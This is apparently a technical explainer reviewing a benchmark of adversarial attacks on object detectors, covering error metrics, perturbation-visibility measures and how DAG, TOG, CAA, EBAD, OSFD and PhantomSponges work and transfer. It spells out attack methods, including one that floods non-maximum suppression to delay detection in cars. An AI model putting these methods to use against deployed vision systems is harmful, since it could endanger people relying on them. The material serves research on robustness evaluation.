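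CSR and AP_loc also weight all objects equally, whereas mAP is the unweighted mean of per-class scores. If half the objects in a dataset are people, an attack that leaves detection of people intact but ruins detection of rarer classes will seem less damaging by CSR than by mAP.

### How error analysis separates the failures

Winter and colleagues took the idea of splitting the score from earlier work on why detectors make mistakes. *TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020) introduced a tool that sorts these mistakes into six types.

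| Error type | What happened |
|---|---|
| Classification | wrong label, IoU of at least 0.5 |
| Localisation | right label, IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 |
| Both | wrong label, IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 |
| Duplicate | right label and place, but another box has already matched the object |
| Background | IoU of at most 0.1 with every object |
| Missed | no box for the object, not even a mislabelled or misplaced one |

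TIDE then measures how much each type matters by correcting all errors of that type and recalculating AP:

$$\Delta \text{AP} = \text{AP}_{\text{corrected}} - \text{AP}$$

For the mislabelling attack on the ten buses, correcting the four wrong labels raises AP from 0.50 to 0.90, a gain of 0.40. TIDE corrects a missed object by removing it from the count of true objects. Here, that raises AP only from 5/10 to 5/9, a gain of 0.06. For the vanishing attack, correcting labels gains nothing, while removing the six missed buses from the count gains 0.60. TIDE therefore distinguishes the two attacks, which CSR does not. It uses only the detector's saved predictions and the annotations, so researchers could apply it to existing attack results without rerunning the attacks.

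AP_loc resembles one of these corrections, because ignoring labels has nearly the same effect as fixing them. For the mislabelling attack both give 0.90.

TIDE corrects each error type separately, starting from the detector's original output each time. Older tools corrected one type after another, and Bolya and colleagues show that this makes the result depend on the order. When they swapped the background and classification corrections in an analysis of Mask R-CNN, background errors seemed much less important. They also criticise an older method by Hoiem and colleagues for counting mislabelled boxes as classification errors even when the boxes were also misplaced. CSR has a similar weakness, since it counts a missed object and a mislabelled one as the same failure.

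Even cleanly separating errors by type does not show which part of the detector failed. *What's in the Black Box?* (2022) found that the errors TIDE labels as localisation errors mostly came from the classification component. This can happen if the detector produces a well-placed box but gives it too low a score, so a badly placed one is kept instead. A fall in AP_loc is therefore weak evidence that an attack has damaged the part of the detector that predicts coordinates.

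### Measuring the size of a perturbation

A perturbation $\delta$ is a long list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel. Papers on attacks usually summarise its size with one of three norms:

$$\|\delta\|_0 = \#\{i : \delta_i \neq 0\}, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$$

The L0 norm counts the changes to an image, the L2 norm combines their sizes, and the L∞ norm is the size of the largest change. ASC, which alters only a few pixels around an object's outline, uses L0. Most attacks on the whole image limit L∞.

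L∞ is a poor guide to what people see. If an attacker changes one of the 921,600 values in a 640 by 480 image by 100, both L2 and L∞ are 100, and hardly anyone would notice. Changing all of the values by 100 raises L2 to 96,000 and makes the picture look completely different, but L∞ is still 100. *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2019) makes the same point with a similar example.

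L2 distinguishes these two cases, but it does not depend on where the changes are. It also grows with the size of the image, so L2 values are comparable only for images of similar size.

### What ε means in each attack

The perturbation budget ε should make attacks comparable, but the four attacks in the benchmark use the symbol in different ways.

In EBAD, ε limits the total change to each pixel value. With ε = 10, the largest change Winter and colleagues measured was exactly 10 in every image. In CAA, ε limits only the change made in each step, and these changes add up. With ε = 10, CAA's largest change averaged 43.5. Raising ε to 30 increased this only to 56.1, although L2 nearly doubled. OSFD's largest change was 7 with ε = 5.

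PhantomSponges uses ε to control L2 instead. The default ε is 70, but the measured L2 is 9,746. Its code probably uses pixel values between 0 and 1, while the benchmark measures them on a scale of 0 to 255.

Attacks listed in a table "at ε = 10" can have very different perturbations, because each attack's code may define the limit differently. Measuring the finished images avoids this problem.

### SSIM and LPIPS

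Two of the benchmark's measures try to come closer to human vision. The older one, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares small windows of the clean image $x$ with the same windows of the attacked image $x'$:

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_x \mu_{x'} + C_1)(2\sigma_{xx'} + C_2)}{(\mu_x^2 + \mu_{x'}^2 + C_1)(\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_{x'}^2 + C_2)}$$

The means $\mu$ measure the brightness of the two windows, the variances $\sigma^2$ measure their contrast, and the covariance $\sigma_{xx'}$ shows whether light and dark areas still occur in the same places. The constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ prevent division by very small numbers. The final score is the average over all windows, and identical images score 1.

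LPIPS, short for learned perceptual image patch similarity, uses a neural network instead of a fixed formula for structure. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, proposed it after finding that networks trained to classify images respond similarly to pictures that people consider similar. The distance is

$$d(x, x') = \sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l} \sum_{h,w} \big\| w_l \odot (\hat{y}^l_{hw} - \hat{y}'^l_{hw}) \big\|_2^2$$

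To compute LPIPS, we run both images through the same network and record the activations in several layers. Winter and colleagues use AlexNet, an early image classifier, from which LPIPS takes five layers. Each layer $l$ has a grid of $H_l$ by $W_l$ positions, with a list of activations at each position. We scale every list to length 1, subtract the attacked image's list from the clean image's, multiply each difference by a weight $w_l$ and add up the squares. We then average these sums over the positions in each layer and add up the layer averages.

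Suppose a position has only two activations, 3 and 4, which become 0.6 and 0.8 after scaling. If the attack changes the activations to 4 and 3, the scaled values become 0.8 and 0.6, and with both weights at 1 the squared difference is 0.08. If the attack doubles the activations to 6 and 8, the scaled values stay the same, so the difference is zero. LPIPS therefore depends on how strongly the network responds to each pattern at a position relative to the others, and much less on how strongly it responds overall.

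The weights come from human judgements. Zhang and colleagues showed people a 64-by-64-pixel patch of a photograph with two distorted versions and asked which was closer to the original. Across their test sets, the classification networks agreed with people's choices 67 to 69 percent of the time even before the researchers adjusted the weights, compared with about 63 percent for L2 and SSIM. People agreed with one another only 74 percent of the time, and guessing would give 50 percent, so these gaps are larger than they look. But the distortions were of kinds such as blur, noise, compression and the flaws of image-processing software, and adversarial perturbations may look different.

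### The measured cost of each attack

Each entry in the table is Winter and colleagues' average over the test images, followed by the standard deviation. The table lists the attacks from least to most visible, as measured by LPIPS.

| Attack | L2 | L∞ | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBAD, ε = 10 | 4,224 ± 385 | 10.0 ± 0.0 | 0.86 ± 0.06 | 0.11 ± 0.07 |
| CAA, ε = 10 | 4,797 ± 379 | 43.5 ± 18.1 | 0.84 ± 0.06 | 0.13 ± 0.08 |
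| OSFD, computed on Faster R-CNN | 7,708 ± 3,081 | 7.0 ± 0.0 | 0.83 ± 0.05 | 0.17 ± 0.08 |
| OSFD, computed on YOLOv3 | 8,256 ± 3,090 | 7.0 ± 0.0 | 0.81 ± 0.04 | 0.20 ± 0.08 |
| PhantomSponges | 9,746 ± 1,258 | 90.0 ± 14.4 | 0.74 ± 0.08 | 0.23 ± 0.10 |
| CAA, ε = 30 | 9,464 ± 717 | 56.1 ± 15.5 | 0.63 ± 0.11 | 0.31 ± 0.13 |
| EBAD, ε = 30 | 12,339 ± 1,170 | 30.0 ± 0.0 | 0.53 ± 0.13 | 0.40 ± 0.14 |
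| EBAD, ε = 50 | 20,282 ± 2,065 | 50.0 ± 0.0 | 0.37 ± 0.12 | 0.62 ± 0.16 |

Winter and colleagues' main conclusion is that L∞ is misleading. Their leading example is OSFD computed on YOLOv3, which has the lowest L∞ in the table (7) but an LPIPS of 0.20, nearly double the 0.11 of EBAD at ε = 10. They also looked at the images and concluded that OSFD is clearly not the least visible attack.

L∞ in this example is not directly comparable with the other three measures, though, because OSFD resizes each image before attacking it. Winter and colleagues measured L∞ at that size but calculated the others after returning the image to its original size. The photographs in VOC2007 are at most 500 pixels on a side, so they have at most 750,000 colour values. If OSFD changed every one by 7, L2 would be at most about 6,060, but the measured average is 8,256. Some values must therefore have changed by more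 than 7, so the resizing must have altered the images as well. The large spread in OSFD's L2 fits this explanation, because resizing damages a photograph with fine detail more than a smooth one.

Part of OSFD's LPIPS may therefore come from resizing blur rather than the attack. Winter and colleagues could have tested this by measuring the LPIPS of clean images resized in the same way, but they report no such control.

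Results for attacks other than OSFD also count against L∞ as a measure of visibility. CAA at ε = 10 has a higher L∞ than EBAD at ε = 30 (43.5 against 30), but only a third of the LPIPS. PhantomSponges has the highest L∞ and a moderate LPIPS. CAA and PhantomSponges presumably make a few large changes and many small ones, while EBAD changes a larger share of the pixels by close to its limit.

The table also shows that CAA and EBAD are about equally visible at ε = 10, even though ε means different things in the two attacks. Comparing their damage at this setting is therefore fairer than it would seem from their L∞ values.

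Winter and colleagues suggest L2 as a better limit for future attacks because it tracks LPIPS more closely. They say that a lower L2 consistently comes with a lower LPIPS, but PhantomSponges has a slightly higher L2 than CAA at ε = 30 and a clearly lower LPIPS. SSIM ranks all eight rows in the same order as LPIPS, so the neural network in LPIPS adds nothing to the older SSIM formula for ranking these attacks by average visibility.

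Average LPIPS scores don't show how much visibility varies between images. CAA at ε = 30 has an average LPIPS of 0.31 with a standard deviation of 0.13, so scores of 0.18 and 0.44 are both ordinary. For EBAD at ε = 10, the standard deviation is 9 percent of the average for L2 but about 64 percent for LPIPS. Nearly the same amount of pixel change therefore gives very different LPIPS scores in different photographs, probably because noise stands out more against a clear sky than against leaves. Winter and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge visibility image by image. An average LPIPS of 0.2 could describe an attack that is faint in every image or one that is invisible in most images and obvious in the rest.

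### Does LPIPS predict what people notice?

Winter and colleagues write that changes are hardly perceptible when an attack's average LPIPS is below 0.2 and that artefacts are visible above 0.3. They based these thresholds on their own impression of the images, did not test them on other viewers, and say that finding the true level would need a separate study.

*RAID* (2025), a dataset of adversarial images for testing software that recognises AI-generated pictures, is more cautious and does not call even its weakest perturbations imperceptible, on the grounds that a low LPIPS shows only low measured distortion. Its images have an average LPIPS of 0.09 at a budget of 8, 0.24 at 16 and 0.40 at 32, roughly in line with EBAD's values.

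The best support for LPIPS comes from Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*. They created adversarial images with seven kinds of attack, each at three strengths, and showed 2,800 pairs of images to people online. Each participant saw one image for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second and then the other image, and said whether the two were the same. From about 14,000 answers, they calculated how often people noticed each attack. LPIPS based on AlexNet had a correlation of 0.94 with these rates, and L2 had a lower one.

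A correlation of 0.94 is very high, but it is between averages over groups of images. It shows that LPIPS can distinguish conspicuous attacks from faint ones, which is how the benchmark mostly uses it, but not that LPIPS can predict whether someone will notice the change in a particular photograph. Laidlaw and colleagues also used a version of LPIPS without the learned weights and with a square root, so their distances cannot be used to test thresholds of 0.2 and 0.3 on the usual scale.

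Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, ran a smaller study under controlled lighting. Eighteen viewers compared 360 adversarial images with the originals and rated the damage from "imperceptible" to "very annoying". SSIM had a correlation of 0.94 with the ratings, and another measure, MAD, had the highest at 0.98. The study did not include LPIPS, so it gives no reason to prefer LPIPS to SSIM. The distortion also ranged from invisible to severe, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve.

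Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, reached the more negative conclusion that none of the measures they tested matched human vision, including the pixel norms, SSIM and distances between neural-network features. They asked people to increase a perturbation until they could just see it, and analysed the answers of 42 attentive participants. A measure that matched human vision would have the same value at that point for every kind of perturbation. In a picture of a cat, people typically noticed a change of 12 across a large square, but noticed a change to a small rectangle only when it reached 35. The typical threshold was 62 when the researchers altered 288 red values scattered over the picture, and 37 when they altered the same number around the cat's eyes. No pixel norm can account for this last difference, because it depends entirely on where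 people look.

The results of Sen and colleagues are compatible with the high correlations in the other two studies, because a measure can rise steadily with visibility across a wide range of attacks and still have no fixed value at which changes become visible. Sen and colleagues' evidence is narrow, since they used only three pictures, and eight of the ten perturbations were artificial patterns such as squares and dots.

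LPIPS is also weak because it depends on a neural network that attackers can fool. *E-LPIPS* (2019) constructed pairs of images that look different but have a small LPIPS distance, and nearly identical pairs with a large one. *R-LPIPS* (2023) produced large distances with changes of at most 5 percent of the pixel range. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) examines how imperceptible changes can reverse the results of such metrics.

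None of the four attacks in the benchmark is designed to manipulate LPIPS. But OSFD distorts a detector's internal features, and some of that distortion might carry over to AlexNet and raise the LPIPS score without making the image look worse. Like the resizing, this would make OSFD seem more visible than it is, so correcting for it would strengthen OSFD's lead over EBAD.

All three studies with human viewers used attacks on classifiers, and the participants could compare each adversarial image with the original. Someone checking security camera footage has no clean copy and may miss changes that would be obvious side by side. Testing the thresholds of 0.2 and 0.3 would require showing people the benchmark's own images, with and without the originals.

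## How do the compared attacks work?

All the attacks in this comparison change pixels by following a gradient, as PGD does. They differ in the quantity whose gradient they follow: a detector's own outputs, the combined losses of several detectors, the features inside the backbone, or the number of boxes that reach the final clean-up step. This choice largely determines which errors an attack causes, and it means that each attack works or fails on other detectors for a different reason.

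### DAG and TOG: attacking the detector's own outputs

DAG, short for Dense Adversary Generation, appeared in 2017 and was one of the first gradient attacks on detectors. It attacks the labels of the region proposals in a two-stage detector such as Faster R-CNN. Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens*, describe the procedure. The attacker first loosens the rule that removes overlapping proposals, so that a proposal disappears only if it overlaps another by more than 90 percent. This leaves many more proposals to attack. The attacker then picks a random wrong label $c'$ for each one and repeats the update

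$$r_t = \nabla_{x_t} \sum_{j} z_j \big[\, p_j^{c} - p_j^{c'} \,\big], \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t - \frac{\alpha}{\|r_t\|_\infty}\, r_t$$

Here $p_j^c$ is the detector's confidence in the correct class for proposal $j$, $p_j^{c'}$ is its confidence in the wrong class, and $z_j$ is 1 for proposals on an object and 0 for background. If a proposal around a dog has a confidence of 0.90 for "dog" and 0.02 for "cat", the difference is 0.88, and the attack aims to reduce it at each step until the confidence for "cat" is higher. The most sensitive pixel value changes by $\alpha$ per step and the others change proportionally less, whereas PGD changes them all by the same amount.

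Attacking many overlapping proposals at once makes sense because a correctly labelled neighbour could otherwise replace the one that the attacker has fooled. But an attacker can compute DAG only on two-stage detectors, since one-stage detectors have no proposals. *Transferable Adversarial Examples for Anchor Free Object Detection* (2021) describes the transfer of DAG's images from Faster R-CNN to two one-stage detectors, CenterNet and SSD300, as very poor.

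TOG (Targeted Objectness Gradient), which Chow and colleagues introduced in 2020, works on both kinds of detector because it uses the training loss, which every detector has. It comes in four versions.

| Version | What the attacker does |
|---|---|
| Untargeted | raises the whole loss for the true objects |
| Vanishing | lowers the objectness loss for an empty scene |
| Fabrication | raises the objectness loss for an empty scene |
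| Mislabelling | lowers the loss for the true boxes with false labels |

The vanishing and fabrication versions are the same formula with opposite signs. If the scene is supposed to be empty, the true objectness value is 0 for every candidate box, and the objectness loss reduces to

$$L_{\text{obj}}(x, \emptyset) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log(1 - \hat{o}_i)$$

A candidate with an objectness score of 0.9 adds 2.3 to this sum, and one with a score of 0.1 adds 0.1. Lowering the sum pushes scores towards 0, so the detector misses objects, while raising it makes the detector report objects in the background.

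TOG's objective does not account for whether a perturbation works on a second detector. Winter and colleagues computed TOG perturbations on the YOLOv3 implementation that comes with the attack, then tested the images on MMDetection's YOLOv3. The untargeted version lowered mAP from 78.7 to 1.9 on the first model but only from 75.8 to 59.5 on the second. The vanishing version lowered it to 17.2 on the first and 66.9 on the second. The two models share an architecture, so most of the perturbation's effect must have depended on the particular trained weights or on software details such as image resizing.

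### CAA: a consistent set of false labels

CAA (Context-Aware Transfer Attack) tries to make a detector give one chosen object a particular false label, and it also changes the labels of other objects in the image to make that label more plausible. *Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection* (Cai, Xie and colleagues, 2022) bases this on the observation that detectors use the whole scene. For example, it is hard to get a cow in a field labelled as a sofa, but that label fits the scene better if the person and the other cow beside it are labelled as chairs.

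Before attacking, the attacker uses a set of annotated photographs to measure how often each pair of classes appears together, how far apart the two usually are, and how large they usually are. The attack on an image then has four steps.

1. The attacker chooses an object and a false label for it, for example a bird that should become a table.
2. The attacker computes a perturbation for this change alone and tests the image on the detector under attack.
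3. If the attack fails, the attacker adds a "helper" object. Its label comes from a random draw weighted by how often each class appears together with the false label. In the paper's example, chairs have a probability of 0.46 of appearing with a table, so a second bird in the image becomes a chair.
4. The attacker computes a new perturbation and tests again, with up to five helpers. When the image has no more objects to relabel, the attacker inserts phantom ones at the typical distance and size.

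To compute the perturbation, CAA uses TOG's mislabelling approach on several surrogates at once. It minimises a weighted sum of their losses for the planned boxes and labels:

$$L = \alpha_1 L_1 + \alpha_2 L_2 + \dots + \alpha_N L_N, \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1$$

The attack queries the victim detector at most six times and uses the results only to decide when to stop. In the benchmark by Winter and colleagues, CAA has no victim detector.

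CAA might transfer for two reasons. A perturbation that fools two different surrogates is less likely to depend on quirks of either, and a plausible scene might also fool an unknown detector. Cai and colleagues tested the second reason with a control that gave the helpers random labels and positions. The table gives the average success rate on six detectors that were not surrogates, using VOC images and a maximum change of 10 per pixel value.

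| Attack plan | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Relabel only the chosen object | 17.6 |
| Add random helpers | 26.7 |
| Add helpers that fit the context | 29.2 |

Random helpers alone account for about four fifths of the improvement. At the other settings in the paper, which include COCO images and larger changes, their share ranges from about half to four fifths. Context helps on average, but less than the attack's name suggests. Random helpers may do so well partly because each one gives the attacker another try at the detector, while an attack on a single object presumably gets only one.

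The experiments in CAA's own paper limit the total change to 10, 20 or 30. Winter and colleagues point out that in the benchmark, $\epsilon$ limits only each step. At $\epsilon = 10$, the largest change there averaged 43.5. CAA could therefore change the image more in the benchmark than in its own paper.

### EBAD: balancing several surrogates

EBAD (Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction) comes from some of the same researchers and also combines the losses of several surrogates. It drops the context and focuses on the weights $\alpha_i$, because detectors' losses differ greatly in size. For mislabelling attacks, YOLOv3's loss is nearly 60 times as large as Faster R-CNN's. With equal weights, YOLOv3's loss therefore determines the direction of almost every step, and the attack hardly affects Faster R-CNN.

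In the EBAD paper, Cai and colleagues correct this with weights that depend on the image and the desired false output:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{N} L_j}{N\, L_i}$$

Multiplying both sides by $L_i$ shows that each weighted loss $\alpha_i L_i$ equals the average of all the losses, so every surrogate contributes the same amount. If the two losses are 60 and 1, the average is 30.5 and the weights are about 0.51 and 30.5. CAA fixes the ratio of the two weights at 4, which still leaves YOLOv3's weighted loss much larger. The balance is only approximate because the steps depend on the gradients of the losses, and equal losses can have unequal gradients.

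EBAD then adjusts the weights to the victim, the detector that the attacker queries:

$$\alpha^{*} = \arg\min_{\alpha}\; L_v\big( f_v(x^{*}(\alpha)),\, y^{*} \big)$$

Here $x^*(\alpha)$ is the adversarial image produced by the weights $\alpha$, $f_v$ is the victim, $L_v$ is its loss and $y^*$ is the output the attacker wants. The attacker cannot compute this minimum directly, so they search for it, starting from the balanced weights. They raise or lower one weight by a fixed amount, compute a new adversarial image with PGD and query the victim. They keep whichever value gives the lowest victim loss, then move on to the next weight. The search stops as soon as the victim makes the desired mistake. Success rates rise most in the first two queries and level off by the tenth.

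The table shows what each idea contributes, again for VOC images and a maximum change of 10, with five queries. The first two columns of numbers are results for the surrogates, and the third is the average over five other detectors, including DETR.

| Weights | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv3 | Five others | DETR alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 27.9 | 91.5 | 9.8 | 5.6 |
| Adjusted to the victim only | 61.4 | 99.4 | 24.2 | 15.4 |
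| Balanced only | 71.1 | 85.7 | 27.9 | 12.2 |
| Balanced, then adjusted | 86.0 | 96.9 | 48.7 | 29.0 |

Balancing raises the success rate on Faster R-CNN from 28 to 71 percent and lowers it by only 6 points on YOLOv3. It also nearly triples the success rate on five detectors outside the ensemble, which supports the idea that an attack transfers better if it fools all its surrogates. CAA averages 27.2 percent on the same five detectors, about as much as balancing alone.

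The row with balanced weights is probably the best guide to how EBAD should perform in the benchmark, where its victim is always one of its own surrogates. Without feedback from the victim, the success rate on DETR falls from 29 to 12 percent. Adding surrogates can make up for part of this drop. In the EBAD paper, using five surrogates instead of two raised the success rate on DETR from 29 to 53 percent, with the victim's feedback in both cases. However, the attacker has to find, store and run each one.

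### OSFD: distorting the features around objects

OSFD (Object-Aware Significant Feature Distortion) attacks the features that the backbone passes to the detection head, without using the detector's boxes, labels or loss. In *Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection Using Object-Aware Significant Feature Distortion* (2024), Ding, Chen and colleagues argue that heads vary greatly between detectors but backbones are often similar or identical. Distorting the features should therefore harm the predictions of any head that receives them.

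The attack relies on two properties of backbone features. They have high values where there are objects, and when someone rotates or resizes the image slightly, the features move along with it. OSFD maximises the loss

$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{N_i} \sum_{j=1}^{N_i} \big( F_{ij}(T(\tilde{x})) - k\, F_{ij}(x) \big)^2$$

where $F_{ij}$ is the $j$-th of the $N_i$ feature values at stage $i$ of the backbone, $x$ is the clean image, $\tilde{x}$ is the adversarial image, $T$ is a random transformation and $k$ is an amplification factor, which Ding and colleagues set to 3. The attack pushes the features of the transformed adversarial image as far as possible from three times the clean features.

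For example, suppose the transformation moves features one position to the right along a strip of seven positions across an object. At the start of the attack, these features are almost the same in the adversarial image as in the clean one.

| | Background | Edge | Object | Object | Object | Edge | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean features | 0 | 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Clean features times 3 | 0 | 12 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 12 | 0 |
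| Transformed adversarial features | 0 | 0 | 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Difference | 0 | −12 | −26 | −20 | −20 | −2 | +4 |

To make the squared differences larger, the attack lowers the features where the difference is negative and raises them where it is positive. This suppresses the object and strengthens the background just outside its edge. The detection head may then miss the object and report false boxes around it. Ding and colleagues saw both effects on the surrogates. Other detectors did not always report false boxes, but they still missed the original object.

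The same strip shows why both $k$ and the transformation matter. With $k = 1$, the difference in the middle of the object would be zero, so the attack would not suppress features there at first. Without the transformation, no difference would be positive, so the attack would suppress features but never strengthen the surroundings.

The transformation has three parts. The attack either rotates the image by up to 7 degrees around a point near the centre of an object or of the whole image, or enlarges it by up to 10 percent and pads it. It then blurs the result. The maximum enlargement depends on the size of a randomly chosen object:

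$$s = \min\left(1 + 0.8\, \frac{b}{I},\; 1.1\right)$$

where $b$ is the height of the object's box and $I$ is the height of the image. An object 80 pixels high in an 800-pixel image allows an enlargement of 8 percent, and anything above 100 pixels reaches the limit of 10 percent. OSFD needs to know where the objects are for this step. Ding and colleagues take the positions from the annotations, although an attacker without annotations could presumably use the surrogate's own predictions.

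Ding and colleagues ran 200 steps with a maximum change of 5 and removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. The scores below are the average mAP of seven other detectors after an attack computed on Faster R-CNN. The mAP here is the stricter COCO average, so the scores are lower than in the benchmark by Winter and colleagues.

| Version | mAP of other detectors |
|---|---|
| No attack | 62.2 |
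| OSFD's loss, no transformation | 19.5 |
| OSFD's loss, ordinary random resizing and padding | 5.8 |
| Full OSFD without rotation | 6.2 |
| Full OSFD | 3.9 |

A transformation is essential, but random resizing and padding, a standard technique from attacks on classifiers, gives most of the benefit of the augmentation that Ding and colleagues designed. Resizing and padding do not use the positions of objects, so the "object-aware" part of their augmentation adds comparatively little.

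### PhantomSponges: flooding non-maximum suppression

PhantomSponges slows a detector down by exploiting non-maximum suppression, the step that removes duplicate boxes. Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues developed it in *Phantom Sponges* (2022) for YOLO detectors in cars, where a late detection can be as dangerous as a wrong one.

A YOLO detector always outputs the same number of candidate boxes for images of a given size. It first discards all candidates with a confidence below a threshold, here 0.25. Non-maximum suppression then works through the remaining boxes of each class:

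1. Sort the boxes by confidence.
2. Keep the most confident box and discard every other box whose IoU with it is above a limit, here 0.45.
3. Repeat with the boxes that are left until none remain.

Suppose four boxes labelled "dog" have confidences of 0.95, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.60. The second overlaps the first with an IoU of 0.80, the fourth overlaps the third with an IoU of 0.65, and no other pair overlaps much. The first round compares the 0.95 box with the other three, keeps it and discards the 0.90 box. The second round compares the remaining two, keeps the 0.70 box and discards the 0.60 box. If none of the four overlapped, the procedure would discard nothing and need 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 comparisons instead of 4.

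If $n$ boxes do not overlap, they need $n(n-1)/2$ comparisons. Shapira and colleagues call the running time factorial, but it is quadratic, which is still enough for an attack. A normal driving image passes about 80 boxes to this step, which need at most 3,160 comparisons. The strongest version of PhantomSponges passes 19,200 boxes, which can need up to 184 million.

To achieve this, the attacker looks for one perturbation $P$ that minimises a sum of three terms over many images:

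$$\min_{P}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\lambda_1 L_{\text{max objects}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{area}} + \lambda_3 L_{\text{IoU}}\big]$$

The first term is the average amount by which the candidates' confidences fall short of 0.25. Confidences of 0.05, 0.20 and 0.60, for example, give shortfalls of 0.20, 0.05 and 0. Raising a candidate's confidence further once it has crossed the threshold doesn't improve this term, so the optimisation shifts to the remaining candidates. The second term is the average area of the boxes that pass the threshold. Smaller boxes overlap less, so non-maximum suppression discards fewer of them in each round. The third term compares the detector's final boxes with and without the perturbation and penalises the loss of any original box, so that the detector still finds the real objects and the attack is harder to notice.

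Shapira and colleagues minimise this sum with a version of PGD that limits the L2 norm. They trained the perturbation on 1,500 images and tested it on 500 others. The training needs no annotations because the attack compares the detector only with itself. An attacker can add the same perturbation to every frame of a video. On driving videos, it raised the processing time per frame from 24.7 to 62.2 milliseconds, which cut the rate from about 40 frames per second to 16.

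The first and third terms conflict, since thousands of phantom boxes tend to crowd out real ones. Shapira and colleagues set $\lambda_3 = 1 - \lambda_1$ to control the balance between them. With a budget of 30 and $\lambda_1 = 0.6$, the attack passed 9,000 boxes to non-maximum suppression, and the detector still found 77 percent of the objects it had detected before. With a budget of 70 and $\lambda_1 = 1$, the attack passed 19,200 boxes, and the detector found only 18 percent of the original objects.

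Winter and colleagues used $\lambda_1 = 1$. If they kept the original paper's rule for $\lambda_3$, the term that preserves real objects was switched off in their benchmark. They nevertheless attribute the attack's small effect on CSR, a drop of about 11 percent on YOLOv3, to its being designed to preserve the original detections. This explanation is hard to accept because, with the same settings on VOC images, Shapira and colleagues found that only 3.7 percent of the original objects survived. Their test used YOLOv5 and counted only boxes with a confidence above 0.25, which may explain part of the difference, but the attack probably behaved differently in the benchmark than in its original paper.

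The small drop in mAP is easier to understand. Raising the confidence of phantom boxes far above 0.25 doesn't help the attack, so most of them should rank below the real detections, where they hardly affect average precision.

PhantomSponges is unlikely to transfer between detectors, because it depends on how one YOLO version assigns confidence to its candidates. When Shapira and colleagues computed the perturbation on YOLOv5 and tested it on YOLOv3, only about 10 boxes per image reached non-maximum suppression, fewer than without an attack. The detector also found only 10 percent of the original objects, so the perturbation had in effect become a vanishing attack. Training the perturbation on three YOLO versions together again produced large numbers of boxes on all three. DETR has no non-maximum suppression, so phantom boxes could corrupt its output but could not slow it down in this way.

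### The attacks side by side

The table lists the surrogates that Winter and colleagues used and the average time per image they measured on one NVIDIA TITAN RTX graphics card.

| Attack | Intended failure | What it attacks | Surrogates in the benchmark | What the attacker needs | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAG | mislabelling | class scores of proposals | not included | full access to a two-stage detector | not measured |
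| TOG | four versions | training loss | not included | full access to a detector | not measured |
| CAA | mislabelling | combined training losses | Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 | full access to the surrogates, statistics on which objects appear together | 84 s |
| EBAD | mislabelling | balanced training losses | Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 | full access to the surrogates, the victim's loss | 17 s |
| OSFD | random output | backbone features | Faster R-CNN, YOLOv3 or Mask R-CNN | access to one backbone, positions of objects | 44 s |
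| PhantomSponges | fabrication, delay | boxes entering non-maximum suppression | YOLOv3 | full access to a YOLO detector, training images | almost none after training |

At these speeds, 1,000 images take about 23 hours with CAA, 12 hours with OSFD and 5 hours with EBAD. The differences probably come from how often each attack restarts. CAA computes a new perturbation for every helper, while EBAD stops as soon as it fools its victim, which tends to happen early when the victim is also a surrogate. Of the four benchmarked attacks, only PhantomSponges would be fast enough to alter live video on this hardware.

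### Shared features or shared outputs?

CAA, EBAD and OSFD are all designed to transfer between detectors. CAA and EBAD attack the outputs of several detectors, because whatever fools all of them may also fool others. OSFD attacks the features of a single detector, because other detectors may use similar ones. Attacking features predates OSFD. *Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Image and Video Object Detection* (2018) introduced UEA, which trains a neural network to produce perturbations that disturb both the class scores and the backbone's features. That paper reports better transfer between Faster R-CNN and the one-stage detector SSD than earlier attacks.

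A detector's outputs depend on the whole detector, including a head that other detectors don't share, so an attack on the outputs may exploit a weakness of that head. This is the argument for attacking features instead. *MFA*, a paper on physical attacks, makes the same argument and warns that attacks on the outputs can get stuck in solutions that work for only one model.

Ding and colleagues' experiments are a fairly direct test because all the attacks in a group of several use the same random resizing and the same momentum, which smooths the steps. TOG represents attacks on outputs. NRDM, an attack from image classification, maximises the distance between clean and adversarial features, which amounts to OSFD's loss with $k = 1$. The scores are again the average mAP of seven other detectors, so lower scores mean better transfer. VFNet is a one-stage detector with a ResNet-50 backbone.

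| Surrogate | TOG (outputs) | NRDM (features, k = 1) | OSFD's loss (features, k = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 37.3 | 27.2 | 15.0 |
| VFNet | 21.5 | 13.8 | 5.1 |
| Faster R-CNN | 13.0 | 14.7 | 5.8 |
| Mask R-CNN | 12.3 | 12.3 | 8.5 |

OSFD's loss transfers best from all four surrogates. NRDM beats TOG on only two of them, ties on one and loses on Faster R-CNN, although Ding and colleagues conclude that attacking features generally transfers better. How an attack distorts the features therefore also matters. Suppressing objects while strengthening their surroundings works much better than pushing the features away from their clean values in any direction.

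Attacks on outputs can also exploit a shared backbone, because their gradients pass through it on the way to the pixels. TOG perturbations that Ding and colleagues computed on VFNet lowered the mAP of DETR from 62.3 to 4.6. DETR has a completely different head from VFNet but the same ResNet-50 backbone. The mAP of YOLOX fell only from 71.7 to 40.5. Like VFNet, YOLOX is a one-stage detector without anchors, but it has a different backbone.

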